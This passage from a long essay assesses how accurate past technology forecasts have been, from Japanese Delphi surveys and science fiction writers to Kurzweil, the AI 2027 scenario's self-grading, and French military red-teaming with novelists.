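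| Fye et al. | Technology forecasts that named a year | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length from that year | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |

The measured accuracy of a set of forecasts depends on how they are scored. Kott and Perconti got 76% by averaging the scores, 81% by counting every statement that was at least half true, and 89% by counting every statement that pointed to a line of research that had made progress and still had funding. The last method can count a forecast as correct even if the predicted weapon doesn't exist.

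Under the 30% rule, a forecast three years ahead has to be right to within about 11 months, and one 20 years ahead to within six years. The near-term score of 38% to 39% is therefore less bad than it looks, while the long-range forecasts did badly despite a wider margin. The rule can also count a correct forecast as a failure if the technology arrives early. If someone wrote in 1970 that a device would exist by 2000, and it went on sale in 1985, the forecast was true but counts as a failure because 1985 falls outside the allowed years, 1991 to 2009. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) set out to score at least 400 more long-range forecasts in a similar way. The grant-maker that commissioned the study advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because the study treated every forecast as a claim about an approximate year.

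Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* shows how much the score of a vaguely worded forecast depends on the judge. One forecast from 1964 was that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Another was that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. A judge could mark the second one true because a chess computer had beaten the world champion in 1997, but a judge who required a machine that could hold a conversation would mark it false.

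Judges also know how things turned out, which makes it easier to match a vague forecast to an event. Kott and Perconti's judges sometimes disagreed completely. Most gave full marks to a forecast about whether a tank or gun would operate unmanned, but one gave it none. Albright's panel agreed most on plain statements, such as satellites broadcasting directly to homes, and least on items like new techniques for keeping fit.

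Survey topics can also be too precise. From 1987 on, the Japanese surveys asked when large solar cells made of amorphous silicon would turn more than 20% of sunlight into electricity, and the 2009 panel marked this as unrealised. Ordinary crystalline cells did pass 20%, so the verdict, though correct for amorphous silicon, would have misled a planner interested in cheap solar power. The ninth survey no longer named a material in this topic.

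A success rate means little without knowing how hard the forecasts were. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies* cites a rare 30-year check of 18 predictions about mental health care that researchers made in 1981. Nine predicted that something would happen and nine that it would not. Thirteen (72%) were right. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in 20, so the researchers probably had some skill, but far less than the 72% suggests.

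### Why forecasters miss

People usually attribute errors in these surveys to specialists' optimism about their own field. Tichy (2002), in *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, compared respondents to the German Delphi of 1993 and the Austrian one of 1998 by how much they said they knew. Those who rated themselves top experts were more optimistic than the rest, and those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or government. They underestimated how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to adopt it. Tichy concludes that panels should include people with different levels of expertise. By contrast, Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, analysed Japan's fifth survey and thought it would be more reliable with experts alone.

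Both papers appeared when most of the surveys' dates still lay in the future, so neither could show which group was closer to the truth or whether the more optimistic one was too optimistic. Later checks disagree. Brandes found optimism in Britain, and Kahn and Wiener were plainly overconfident. Fye and his co-authors found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the time an event would take as to underestimate it. That finding may understate the forecasters' optimism, because events that still haven't happened have no date to compare, and forecasts of those events were the most premature. In Japan the direction of the error depended on the field, with life science early and traffic control late.

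Of Tichy's findings, the one about adoption matters most for AI. An engineer at an AI company may be good at predicting when software will be able to do a clerk's job but bad at predicting when firms will let it. A screening panel could ask engineers for the first date and the people who would have to buy, insure or permit the system for the second.

Physical and regulatory bottlenecks are another common explanation for failed forecasts. This fits the gap between information and physical systems in Kott and Perconti's results and in Albright's. Among the Japanese topics, cost was a major obstacle in energy, transport, construction and space, and social problems held up nuclear waste disposal and organ transplants. But technical difficulty was the most frequent reason overall, and it accounted for more than three quarters of the failures in medicine, one of the most heavily regulated fields.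 Life science is also physical, yet it produced most of the topics that were achieved early. These were mostly about understanding or first development, such as a brain-computer interface. The topic that kept slipping, cancer metastasis, needed a treatment that worked in patients.

The distinction between showing that something can be done and doing it reliably at scale may be more useful than the one between software and hardware. It helps explain why Fye and his co-authors found forecasts about autonomous and robotic technology more accurate than those about most other things. Seven of nine Army judges gave full marks to the forecast of a robotic scout vehicle, which they could do because a tested prototype was enough. A scenario in which one robot does something alarming in a demonstration should pass screening more easily than one in which thousands do it every day. The second needs factories,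 repair crews, permits and buyers, and steps of that kind have often taken longer than forecast. AI that exists only as software doesn't need factories, but it still needs permits and buyers unless the user is a criminal.

Albright attributes the success of computing forecasts to trends that were already visible in 1967. Capabilities were rising and costs were falling, and both continued to do so for decades. This agrees with one of the two factors that Fye and his co-authors found to matter. Of the nine forecast attributes they tested, only method and time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate dates.

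The explanation has hardly been tested. Fye and his co-authors said their data did not account for the advantage of computing forecasts. Some of the computing forecasts in Kahn and Wiener's list were also so broad that they would have been hard to get wrong, such as "pervasive business use of computers". Falling costs also don't determine which device will succeed. In the Japanese surveys, topics in electronics and communications were more likely than others to fail because a different technology met the need first. The experts of 1987 expected high-capacity optical memory cards for digital books by 1997, but other kinds of storage were adopted instead. Those of 1971 expected a worldwide network for booking travel by 1980. Travellers did get such a network, and Yokoo counts this as a success although no survey had used the word "internet".

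AI software also has measured trends, and a scenario step that depends only on one of them can be dated with some confidence. A trend in the price of computing is little help in predicting when a firm will lay off its clerks. The record Albright found covers computing in general. Forecasts of thinking machines, like the one from 1964, were also backed by falling computing costs, yet they were imprecise and wrong about timing.

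### The defence that the date is not the point

People who run foresight surveys often answer that accuracy isn't the surveys' purpose. In *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an outline of the twelfth survey, NISTEP says the survey is meant to supply evidence for government science plans and a platform for ministries, funders, universities and companies to discuss the future. Firms and laboratories can also use the results in their research roadmaps. Some researchers on the Delphi method have suggested that the consensus reached in the process may be worth more than the forecast. The futurist Andy Hines, in *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?*, describes forecasts as tools for stimulating thought and calls trying to get a complex future right "futile".

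A company that makes sensors and a university that trains engineers both do better if they expect the same thing at about the same time, and a shared list of 836 topics gives them a common basis for debate. There is little evidence on whether this works in practice. Yoda (2010), in *Perceptions of Domain Experts on Impact of Foresight on Policy-Making*, interviewed and surveyed experts who had taken part in five Japanese exercises between 1996 and 2007 about the exercises' influence on policy. Participants can report the influence they noticed, but not what the ministries would have done without the survey.

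Defending foresight surveys as a way to start discussion and coordinate research, rather than as forecasts, has drawbacks. If a date is only meant to start a discussion, nobody should later quote it as evidence that a technology is ten years off, but publishing a table of years encourages people to do that. When a survey succeeds in steering research money, its record as a forecast also becomes less reliable, because some topics will have been realised thanks to the survey. People can also coordinate around a date that turns out to be wrong. Anyone who planned in 1977 for a way to stop cancer spreading by 1993 would have been disappointed, even if the survey had led to a good discussion.

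Open Philanthropy found that most long-range exercises had no concrete plan to score their forecasts, which leaves forecasters little reason to try hard. Japan is unusual in having repeatedly checked its old forecasts. Hines later rated 107 forecasts for 2025 that he had helped write. He marked as "on track" a forecast that energy use per person in rich countries would fall by a third, even though he noted that this would not happen on present trends.

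The Japanese lists have another gap for screening AI scenarios, which better scoring would not close. Nearly all their topics are things people want, such as cures, cheaper power, smoother traffic and safer software. Panels are asked when these technologies will arrive, not who might misuse them. For the video-call fraud, a panel's answer can help with the first step, estimating when the software will work, but judging what a thief would do with it requires people who specialize in how criminals think.

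## Predictions by science fiction writers, futurists and authors of AI scenarios

Foresight surveys collect short answers from thousands of experts, while novelists, futurists and scenario writers work alone or in small teams, describe a whole future at once, and usually reach many more readers. Researchers and bloggers have tried to score some of their predictions, and the published scores for one futurist, Ray Kurzweil, range from 7% to 86%.

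### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. A common objection is that past thinkers predicted the future badly, and that the few who did well are famous because of it. To test this, Karnofsky looked for people who had made many predictions about technology but were famous for something else. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the mid-20th-century writers often called the "Big Three" of science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to score the predictions in their non-fiction.

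*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes how Arb gathered 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' non-fiction, and searched them with software and by eye for predictions. Scorers marked each prediction as correct, incorrect, or ambiguous (which included near misses), and rated from 1 to 5 how far it departed from what people expected at the time. Karnofsky kept the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. Most had no date, so Arb generally gave them the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions.

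| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, ignoring ambiguous | Share correct, out of all | Share correct among difficult ones, ignoring ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected vehicles to travel a foot or two above the ground. Clarke imagined factories that would use cheap fusion power to extract metals from the sea, perhaps before 2000. Heinlein made contradictory predictions about the common cold, writing in one place that medicine would conquer it and in another that people would probably still be looking for a cure.

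Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was quite impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. He was willing to call the three "mediocre" as a group, but not hopeless. *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (Leech, 2022) sums up Arb's work in much the same way. Karnofsky concluded that people should take forecasts of advanced AI seriously even if those forecasts were only as good as Asimov's.

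I think that is right for deciding what to look into, because a prediction that most people never considered deserves attention if it has an even chance of coming true. The scores are much less useful for deciding when to act, because so many of the dates came from Arb and not from the writers. Arb also left out the novels and short stories, so the scores don't show how often fictional technology becomes real.

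A later test suggests that even counting the predictions takes judgement. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer gave language models a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. The first model found between 6 and 17, depending on the run. A better one matched 10 of Arb's 14 and gave 7 of them the same score as Arb did. It counted two of Arb's predictions, a space station and a return to the Moon, as part of others. Merging predictions like this changes the hit rate even if everyone agrees about what happened.

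### Why Kurzweil's scores differ so much

In September 2022 the programmer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment of futurists. Linch (2022), in *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* summarises it as arguing that, contrary to Karnofsky and Arb, futurists' record is quite bad overall, and that this counts against current attempts at long-range prediction.

Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Most of their predictions were too vague or too distant to score. He rated Patrick Dixon, who writes about business trends, 10% accurate, the inventor Kurzweil 7%, and the physicist Michio Kaku 3%. He took predictions as written and counted near misses as misses. He did not score claims that something "may" happen, since no outcome could make them false.

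| Scorer | Predictions by Kurzweil | What counted as right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 made since the 1990s | Correct, or a year or two out | 86% |
| Volunteers, 2013 | Those he made in 1999 about 2009 | "True" or "weakly true" | About half |
| Volunteers, 2020 | Those he made in 1999 about 2019 | "True" or "weakly true" | About a quarter |
| Luu, 2022 | 59 from a list on Wikipedia | True as written, by the date given | 7% |

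The choice of predictions accounts for part of the gap. Luu used the Wikipedia list because an admirer had cited it as proof of the 86%. He noted that the list omitted Kurzweil's correct forecast that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, and his 2001 forecast that within a decade life expectancy would be rising by more than a year every year. Kurzweil had said it was already rising by almost half a year annually. Luu found the real figure was about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide.

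Strictness about dates explains more of the difference between scorers. Kurzweil expected telephones to translate conversations in the early 2000s. Luu marked this wrong because such systems barely worked in 2010. Phones can now do it, so a scorer who asked only whether the idea was feasible would mark it right.

The way ratings are combined also affects the result. In the 2020 exercise, volunteers rated 105 of Kurzweil's predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and could skip any they liked. Of all the ratings, 12% were "true" and 52% were "false". Luu argued that these totals mean little, and that only 3 of the 105 predictions had an average rating closest to "true". By the same method, only 32 (30%) had an average closest to "false". Averaging on a five-point scale pulls scores towards the middle, so it reduces the number of predictions classed as false as well as the number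 classed as true.

Luu and Karnofsky also asked different questions. Luu asked whether readers could rely on a statement, and Karnofsky asked whether the ideas were worth taking seriously. A panel judging feasibility can accept the looser scoring, but a panel deciding what to prepare for in the next three years needs the stricter scoring, because a prediction that comes true 15 years late is no use as a near-term forecast.

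*Futurism's Track Record* reaches a similar conclusion, based on impressions from reading old predictions. Futurists judged what would be technically feasible far better than educated people of their day, who almost always underestimated it. Futurists were often too optimistic about dates, and nobody predicted long-term social effects very well.

Luu also looked for people with good records, though he admits that he chose them from memory, which favours those who had been right. The software engineer Steve Yegge got about half of his nine predictions for the software industry right, which Luu attributed to Yegge's detailed knowledge. Caplan, the economist who summarised Tetlock's book, had won all 23 of his settled bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Someone using this strategy would miss the rare wild claim that comes true, just as someone who dismissed every threat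 on a ministry's list would miss the rare real one.

### AI 2027

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month account of the next few years. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee, and Scott Alexander is a popular blogger. In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain trains AI systems that speed up its own research. The systems take over coding in early 2027 and are far more capable than people by the end of the year. The story has two endings, one in which the AI race continues and one in which the company slows down.

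Kokotajlo and colleagues said their goal was predictive accuracy, and they gave figures for company revenue, computing power and test scores so that readers could check them. They drew on trend extrapolation, war games, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Few of the scenarios that planners write with Intuitive Logics contain predictions that are as easy to check.

The title of *AI 2027* misled some readers about the date. For Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2027 was the mode (the single most likely year), not the median (the year by which they gave an even chance). The median falls later than the mode when much of the probability is spread over later years. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year less, and the years after 2028 a combined 50%, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2028. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028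 while they were writing the scenario, and suggested reading it as a fast one, around the 80th percentile for speed.

The first outside checks were favourable. *Checking in on AI-2027 (2025)* found that essentially everything the story had set in August 2025 had happened by the end of September. If four months of predicted progress took five, and that pace continued, events the story set 21 months after publication would happen after about 26.

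### How the pace multiplier works

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures each quantity with a pace multiplier, the speed of real progress divided by the speed in the scenario. A value of 1 means progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means it is half as fast.

The value of the leading AI company makes a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The story had the leading company reach $500 billion in June, and OpenAI reached it in October. Counting from April to June gives two months in the story, and counting to October gives six in reality, so

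pace = 2 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.33.

If "June" means the end of June, the story allowed nearly three months and the pace is close to 0.5. The group's own figure was 44%.

Multipliers for the other quantities varied widely:

- **Revenue** was slightly ahead. OpenAI was earning about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, and the story had $18 billion.
- **Coding tests** were far behind. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best real score was 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
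- **The length of coding tasks AI could complete** came out at either 1.04 or 0.66. The group had published a graph that contained an error, and the lower figure compares reality with that graph.
- **Uplift**, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research itself, scored only 17%. The group had decided that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, so by its new figures AI at the end of 2025 was giving about the speed-up that the story had assumed at the start.

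The uplift score shows a weakness in the method, which can give forecasters almost no credit for pace when they get the slope right but the starting point wrong. AI Futures Project also acknowledged that it lacked good data on uplift. It published the story before METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, released a controlled trial in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools.

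The group estimated that overall progress was at about 65% of the story's pace. It averaged within categories first so that computing power, the subject of 7 of the 15 predictions, would not dominate. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. I think the group had good reason to prefer categories, since a company can buy computers on schedule without getting the abilities it expected from them. But the choice of method changes the result by up to 19 points, more than the difference between many competing forecasts.

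Most of the non-numerical predictions were on track as well. As predicted, AI agents sold as personal assistants had struggled to find users, while coding agents were changing how programmers worked. The group admitted that some of these predictions were easy because they were already true in April 2025. It had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the gap between the top American companies was closer to zero to two months.

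The multiplier can also be used to adjust the story's later dates. In the story, AI takes off between about 21 and 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives 32 and 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

### The authors' changing dates

The authors kept revising their own forecasts, separately from the story. The milestones changed, so the rows below are only roughly comparable.

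| When | Forecast | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion, in which AI research by AI feeds on itself | 2027 |
| April 2025 | The same | 2028 |
| Early 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, which a company would keep in preference to its human programmers | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's even chance of a superhuman AI researcher | Before 2029 |
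| November 2026 | All the authors' forecast of a superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows down | Likely in 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster progress in coding, as measured by METR and seen in the growing use of coding agents.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) graded the story again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* and estimated that real events were moving at 70% to 90% of its pace. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. They had also forecast the same milestone by extrapolating three trends (the length of coding tasks, the uplift to programmers and company revenue), and found that the dates from the two methods agreed. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident.

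On 10 November the group published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the rate of progress to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That put AI uplift five months ahead of the scenario, although it had been the group's slowest measure nine months earlier.

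The group now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. In August, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been less than 4% even in the group's most aggressive model.

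Lifland and colleagues estimated a date from the new evidence in several ways. Extending the recent rise in AI's judgement about which research to do gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. Keeping only the simulations from their main model that matched the new pace gave February 2027. They wrote the post quickly and warned that it might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to change the conclusion. They had not determined why their model had been wrong.

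By 18 November others had changed their views too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes how the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel came to expect superintelligence by 2030, and how the AI researcher Paul Christiano warned of a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. It also devotes a section to the many sceptics. Most of these people were responding to the same METR report, so their agreement is less informative than if they had drawn on separate evidence.

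### What critics say about AI 2027

The most detailed criticism of the forecasting model behind the story came from a pseudonymous blogger, titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. One target was a version of the model in which each doubling of the length of task AI can do takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, the one after 3.65, and so on. However many doublings there are, the total never passes

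4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

On this curve, AI can do tasks of unlimited length in less than four years, whether it starts with one-hour or one-second tasks. The forecast therefore depends mostly on the assumption that doubling times shrink, and current measurements hardly affect it.

According to titotal, Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, checked the draft for errors, accepted some of the criticism and promised changes. titotal thought the revised model of June 2025 addressed only some of the objections. In August 2026 the group cited disagreement over how fast the doublings speed up as one reason for adding other methods.

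The early model predicted a superhuman coder in December 2028, but Lifland distrusted it and personally forecast 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 now seemed more accurate, and by November he and his colleagues were forecasting an even more capable system for 2027. His caution was sensible given what he knew, but it moved his forecast away from his later view.

The group also grades its own work. It publishes its figures and reasons, so others can dispute them, but it decides which predictions to include. For the August grading it removed the test-score predictions for mid-2025, where the story had done badly, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. Dropping old items is reasonable, since a forecast for mid-2025 is little evidence of the pace in August 2026, but it means readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to between 70% and 90% came from faster progress. AI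 Futures Project acknowledged that its members might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views when they chose the figures for their models. The same people had picked the inputs to all three extrapolations in August, so the agreement between them was weaker evidence than it looked.

However, the group does not always choose the more alarming date. It moved its forecasts later during 2025, although an earlier date would have drawn more attention to its warnings.

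Several of the story's predictions about governments and the public have failed. In the story, China "wakes up" in mid-2026, and the state merges the country's AI projects and heavily prioritises buying computing power. That had not happened by August. The story also predicted that OpenBrain would be secure against criminal gangs and disgruntled employees by then, but the group doubted that Anthropic or OpenAI was that secure. The group called public attention to AI its biggest error, because the survey it had chosen as the measure showed no increase. It thought people were paying more attention and that it had chosen a poor measure. The story's prediction of a six-month gap between Chinese and American models was close to the measured gap of about seven months.

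Timing is still the main question, and the newest evidence on it is hard to check. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR removed from its public report the evidence for its conclusion that faster growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration. METR described its estimate that AI caused 80% of the acceleration as a guess, and other assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave speeds from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. If the 80% is right, the AI-driven speed-up would be about 1.08 times at the low end and 2.5 times at the high end. The scenario had AI speeding up software research 1.9 times by the end of 2026, so at the low end reality would be well behind it, not five months ahead.

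Sceptics have also made dated predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027 (2025)* predicts that AI will not substantially speed up software projects, and that no one will have made a game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. METR's estimate is already strong evidence against the first prediction. Readers will be able to score the second after July 2027, alongside *AI 2027*.

A ministry that had adjusted every date in the scenario to the 65% pace in February 2026 would have delayed some of its preparations by a year or more, then had to bring them forward again in November. A pace multiplier measures past progress, so it is a poor guide to future progress if the scenario's main claim is that progress will speed up.

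### Two other public scorecards

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Two years later, a reader who runs a website tracking the essay graded eight of its main claims.

| Verdict in mid-2026 | Claims |
|---|---|
| On track | AI outperforms college graduates at much office work; computing power and algorithms improve at the stated rates; investment heads towards a trillion dollars |
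| Wrong | Freely downloadable models fade, and secret methods give the United States a lasting lead |
| Open | AI does an AI researcher's job by 2027; the US government starts its own project by 2027 or 2028 |
| Too early | An intelligence explosion in 2027–2029; superintelligence in the 2030s |

The grader wrote down beforehand what would change each verdict. The verdict on the prediction marked wrong would change if downloadable models trailed secret ones by more than about 18 months for two generations in a row. In mid-2026 the gap was three to six months. One commenter called the prediction a miss, but not a clear one, arguing that downloadable models were still far behind the best and that investors plainly believed secret methods gave a lasting advantage.

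The dispute matters because Aschenbrenner's main policy advice was to lock down the laboratories. If rivals can download a model nearly as good a few months later, guarding the secrets gives only a short lead. The policy depends on his fourth prediction, so the three correct ones about capability and spending don't justify it.

The largest record of near-term predictions comes from the *State of AI Report*, an annual review that ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. State of AI Report (2026) has graded 69 of them, made from 2018 to 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The hit rate is 48% if only full hits count, as Luu would have scored it, 57% if partial hits get half credit, and 59% if partial hits are excluded, as Karnofsky did with ambiguous cases.

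The team predicted industry behavior (75%, with half credit) and research (63%) better than investment or geopolitics (38% each). The last two figures are based on only four predictions each, but they are consistent with the failed predictions about China in *AI 2027*.

The team says most of its misses were predictions made too early. In 2018 it predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. This miss is a useful warning for a panel concerned with the next three years, because the event came only about a year after the panel's window would have closed.

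The team grades its own predictions. It never edits a prediction's wording after publication, and it gives a reason for every verdict. But it doesn't assign probabilities, so readers can't tell whether it had thought a failed prediction was 55% or 95% likely.

### Which predictions people remember

People retell accurate old predictions and mostly forget the wrong ones. Newspapers often recall that Clarke suggested in 1964 that brain surgeons in Edinburgh might one day operate on patients far away. Fewer readers know of Asimov's short story "Everest", in which no one would ever climb the mountain. It appeared seven months after Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay reached the summit, according to Big Issue.

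Some writers will seem good at prediction by chance alone. Suppose a thousand writers each make ten predictions, and each prediction has a 20% chance of coming true. About six of the writers will get six or more right. Anyone who reads only those six will think they are skilled, although on average they will get two of their next ten right, like everyone else. Karnofsky avoided this problem by choosing the three writers for their fame as novelists, and Arb then collected whatever predictions it could find, right or wrong.

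Kokotajlo's reputation has a similar origin, a 2021 blog post called "What 2026 Looks Like" that described AI progress year by year. In *AI 2027*'s announcement he says that he had meant to continue until AI matched people at everything, but "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. The post became famous because much of it came true. It was too cautious in places. For example, he predicted that AI would match human experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's system Cicero had already reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022. The post was too alarming in other places, and Kokotajlo has since acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared.

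Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers picked this post out after the fact, so its accuracy is weak evidence of skill. *AI 2027* is a better test because readers already knew who Kokotajlo was when he made its predictions, and could score all of them. So far they have mostly scored the easier part. Kokotajlo has said that the 2021 post and roughly the first two years of *AI 2027* only had to forecast fairly ordinary growth in AI capabilities. After that, the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development, which he considers much harder to predict.

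## Red teams, fiction writers in government and tabletop exercises

*AI 2027* drew partly on more than a dozen tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and react to one another's moves. Armies have planned with war games since the 19th century, and some governments now also pay outsiders, including novelists, to invent threats. The exercises produce believable stories, but there is much less evidence that they improve decisions.

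### Working backwards from a threat

Threatcasting is one of the clearest procedures. The futurist Brian David Johnson developed it at Arizona State University and has used it with the US Army's cyber institute at West Point. Participants hear short briefings from specialists, then split into small groups and look about ten years ahead. Each group invents a person in a particular place and writes down how a threat reaches them. The group then works backwards to the present, listing "gates", things defenders control and could use to stop the harm, and "flags", events defenders can't control that would show the threat was getting closer. Analysts later compare the groups' stories.

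If a group had done this in 2018 for the video-call fraud, it would have chosen a gang as the adversary, told the story of the finance clerk, and asked what the gang needed.

| What the gang needs | Did it exist in 2018? | What the group might write down |
|---|---|---|
| An imitation of the executive's voice | Yes, companies were starting to sell it | Flag: a theft by voice alone |
| A face that moves convincingly on a live call | Only in research demonstrations | Flag: software that anyone can download |
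| A clerk who can pay on one person's word | Yes, in many companies | Gate: a rule that staff call back first |
| Time to move the money on | Yes | Gate: banks hold unusual transfers |

Live face software was the only missing step, so the group would probably have watched for it. But the thieves who robbed Arup in 2024 seem to have used footage they had prepared beforehand instead. Anyone waiting for the live software could have been unprepared, whereas the call-back rule would have worked against either method.

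Working backwards along one story identifies the steps in that story but can miss other ways of reaching the same outcome. Engineers address this by drawing a fault tree, which starts from the failure and branches at each point into every way it could have come about. Wright, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Improving scenario methodology*, describe a study in which researchers did this for a collapse in energy supply and then asked participants for countermeasures, such as small local generators.

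Threatcasting doesn't assign probabilities to its stories or dates by which its flags should appear. Workshops held around 2016 looked ahead to about 2026, so people can now compare their stories with events, but they can't calculate a Brier score without probabilities.

### France hires science fiction writers

*La Red Team Défense* (Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas, 2022) uses the example of a nuclear missile submarine to explain why the French armed forces ministry wanted stories set between 2030 and 2060. A French submarine of this kind takes more than twenty years to develop and then patrols for about thirty, so one that engineers began to design in 2022 will have to cope with the conflicts of the 2070s. Roussié, Denis-Rémis and Colas all worked for the organisations that ran the programme.

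The ministry started Red Team Défense in 2019 and presented its first results in December 2020. According to Defense News' *French sci-fi writers set out to scare the military establishment* (2021), the team had ten writers and artists. None had military experience, and the minister told them to astonish her officials. The Paris university PSL ran the programme and supplied researchers to advise the team. *Imaginer au-delà de l'imaginaire* (Fayet and Férey, 2023), an outside assessment from the French think tank IFRI, lists four supporting teams, including a "blue team" of ministry staff and a "purple team" of academics.

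The writers began with something that planners considered unthinkable and followed its consequences to an extreme, without trying to find the most likely future. Roussié and colleagues still insist that the scenarios had to be believable, because otherwise officers would spend the whole discussion arguing about plausibility. Plausibility served mainly as what Urueña calls an aid to imagination.

In the first published scenario, climate refugees and people who refuse state-implanted chips build floating cities, found a pirate nation and raid the land for supplies. One of the last, summarised in the Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2023*, concerns a brain implant invented in China in the 2030s that gives people new skills instantly. A rebel movement uses it to turn civilians into soldiers. Selin's reviewers had balked at a similar chip because too little was known about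 where in the brain memory works. For the French scenario to happen, someone would have to solve that problem and millions of people would then have to accept the device, all within about two decades.

The ministry eventually published eight scenarios and kept others secret. In April 2021 Emmanuel Chiva, who then headed the innovation agency behind the programme, said that all of that year's topics were classified. He explained that publishing them could show adversaries where France was weak and suggest ways to attack it. That is a good reason, but it means that the public scenarios are probably less realistic than the secret ones, and that outsiders can't check how many of the secret ones came true. An official with clearance could score the secret scenarios and publish only the totals.

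### What the French programme changed

The ministry reports two main uses. The Agence de l'innovation de défense's *Bilan d'activités 2024* says defence planners used the scenarios as a basis for discussion. An earlier report from the agency says early work on ORION 2026, a large military exercise, drew on the Red Team's methods to put units under strain. Neither report names a decision that the writers' work changed.

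Fayet and Férey found that planners in the ministry widely credited the programme with opening their superiors' minds, particularly on neglected subjects such as the environment and "cognitive warfare" (attacks on how people think). But the programme's ideas had not spread through the whole ministry. Some officials found 2040 to 2060 too remote and could not see how the world would get from the present to the scenario. The public stories also named no real adversary.

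Fayet and Férey don't blame the writers for the missing steps, since the ministry had asked for sudden breaks with the present. That is fair, but a screener needs those steps to mark which of them already exist. Fayet and Férey also think France lacks planning for 10 to 15 years ahead. The successor programme, RADAR, has moved closer to the present. At its first event, in November 2024, students, engineers, company directors and others worked on a crisis set in 2034, according to the Ministère des Armées' *Anticipation stratégique* (2024).

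It is also hard to tell whether the writers influenced the ministry or simply shared its concerns. Roussié and colleagues cite the ministry's new energy strategy as a sign that the pirate story's climate theme was topical. The minister had presented that strategy some months before the story appeared, so the writers may have been following the ministry's interests as much as leading them.

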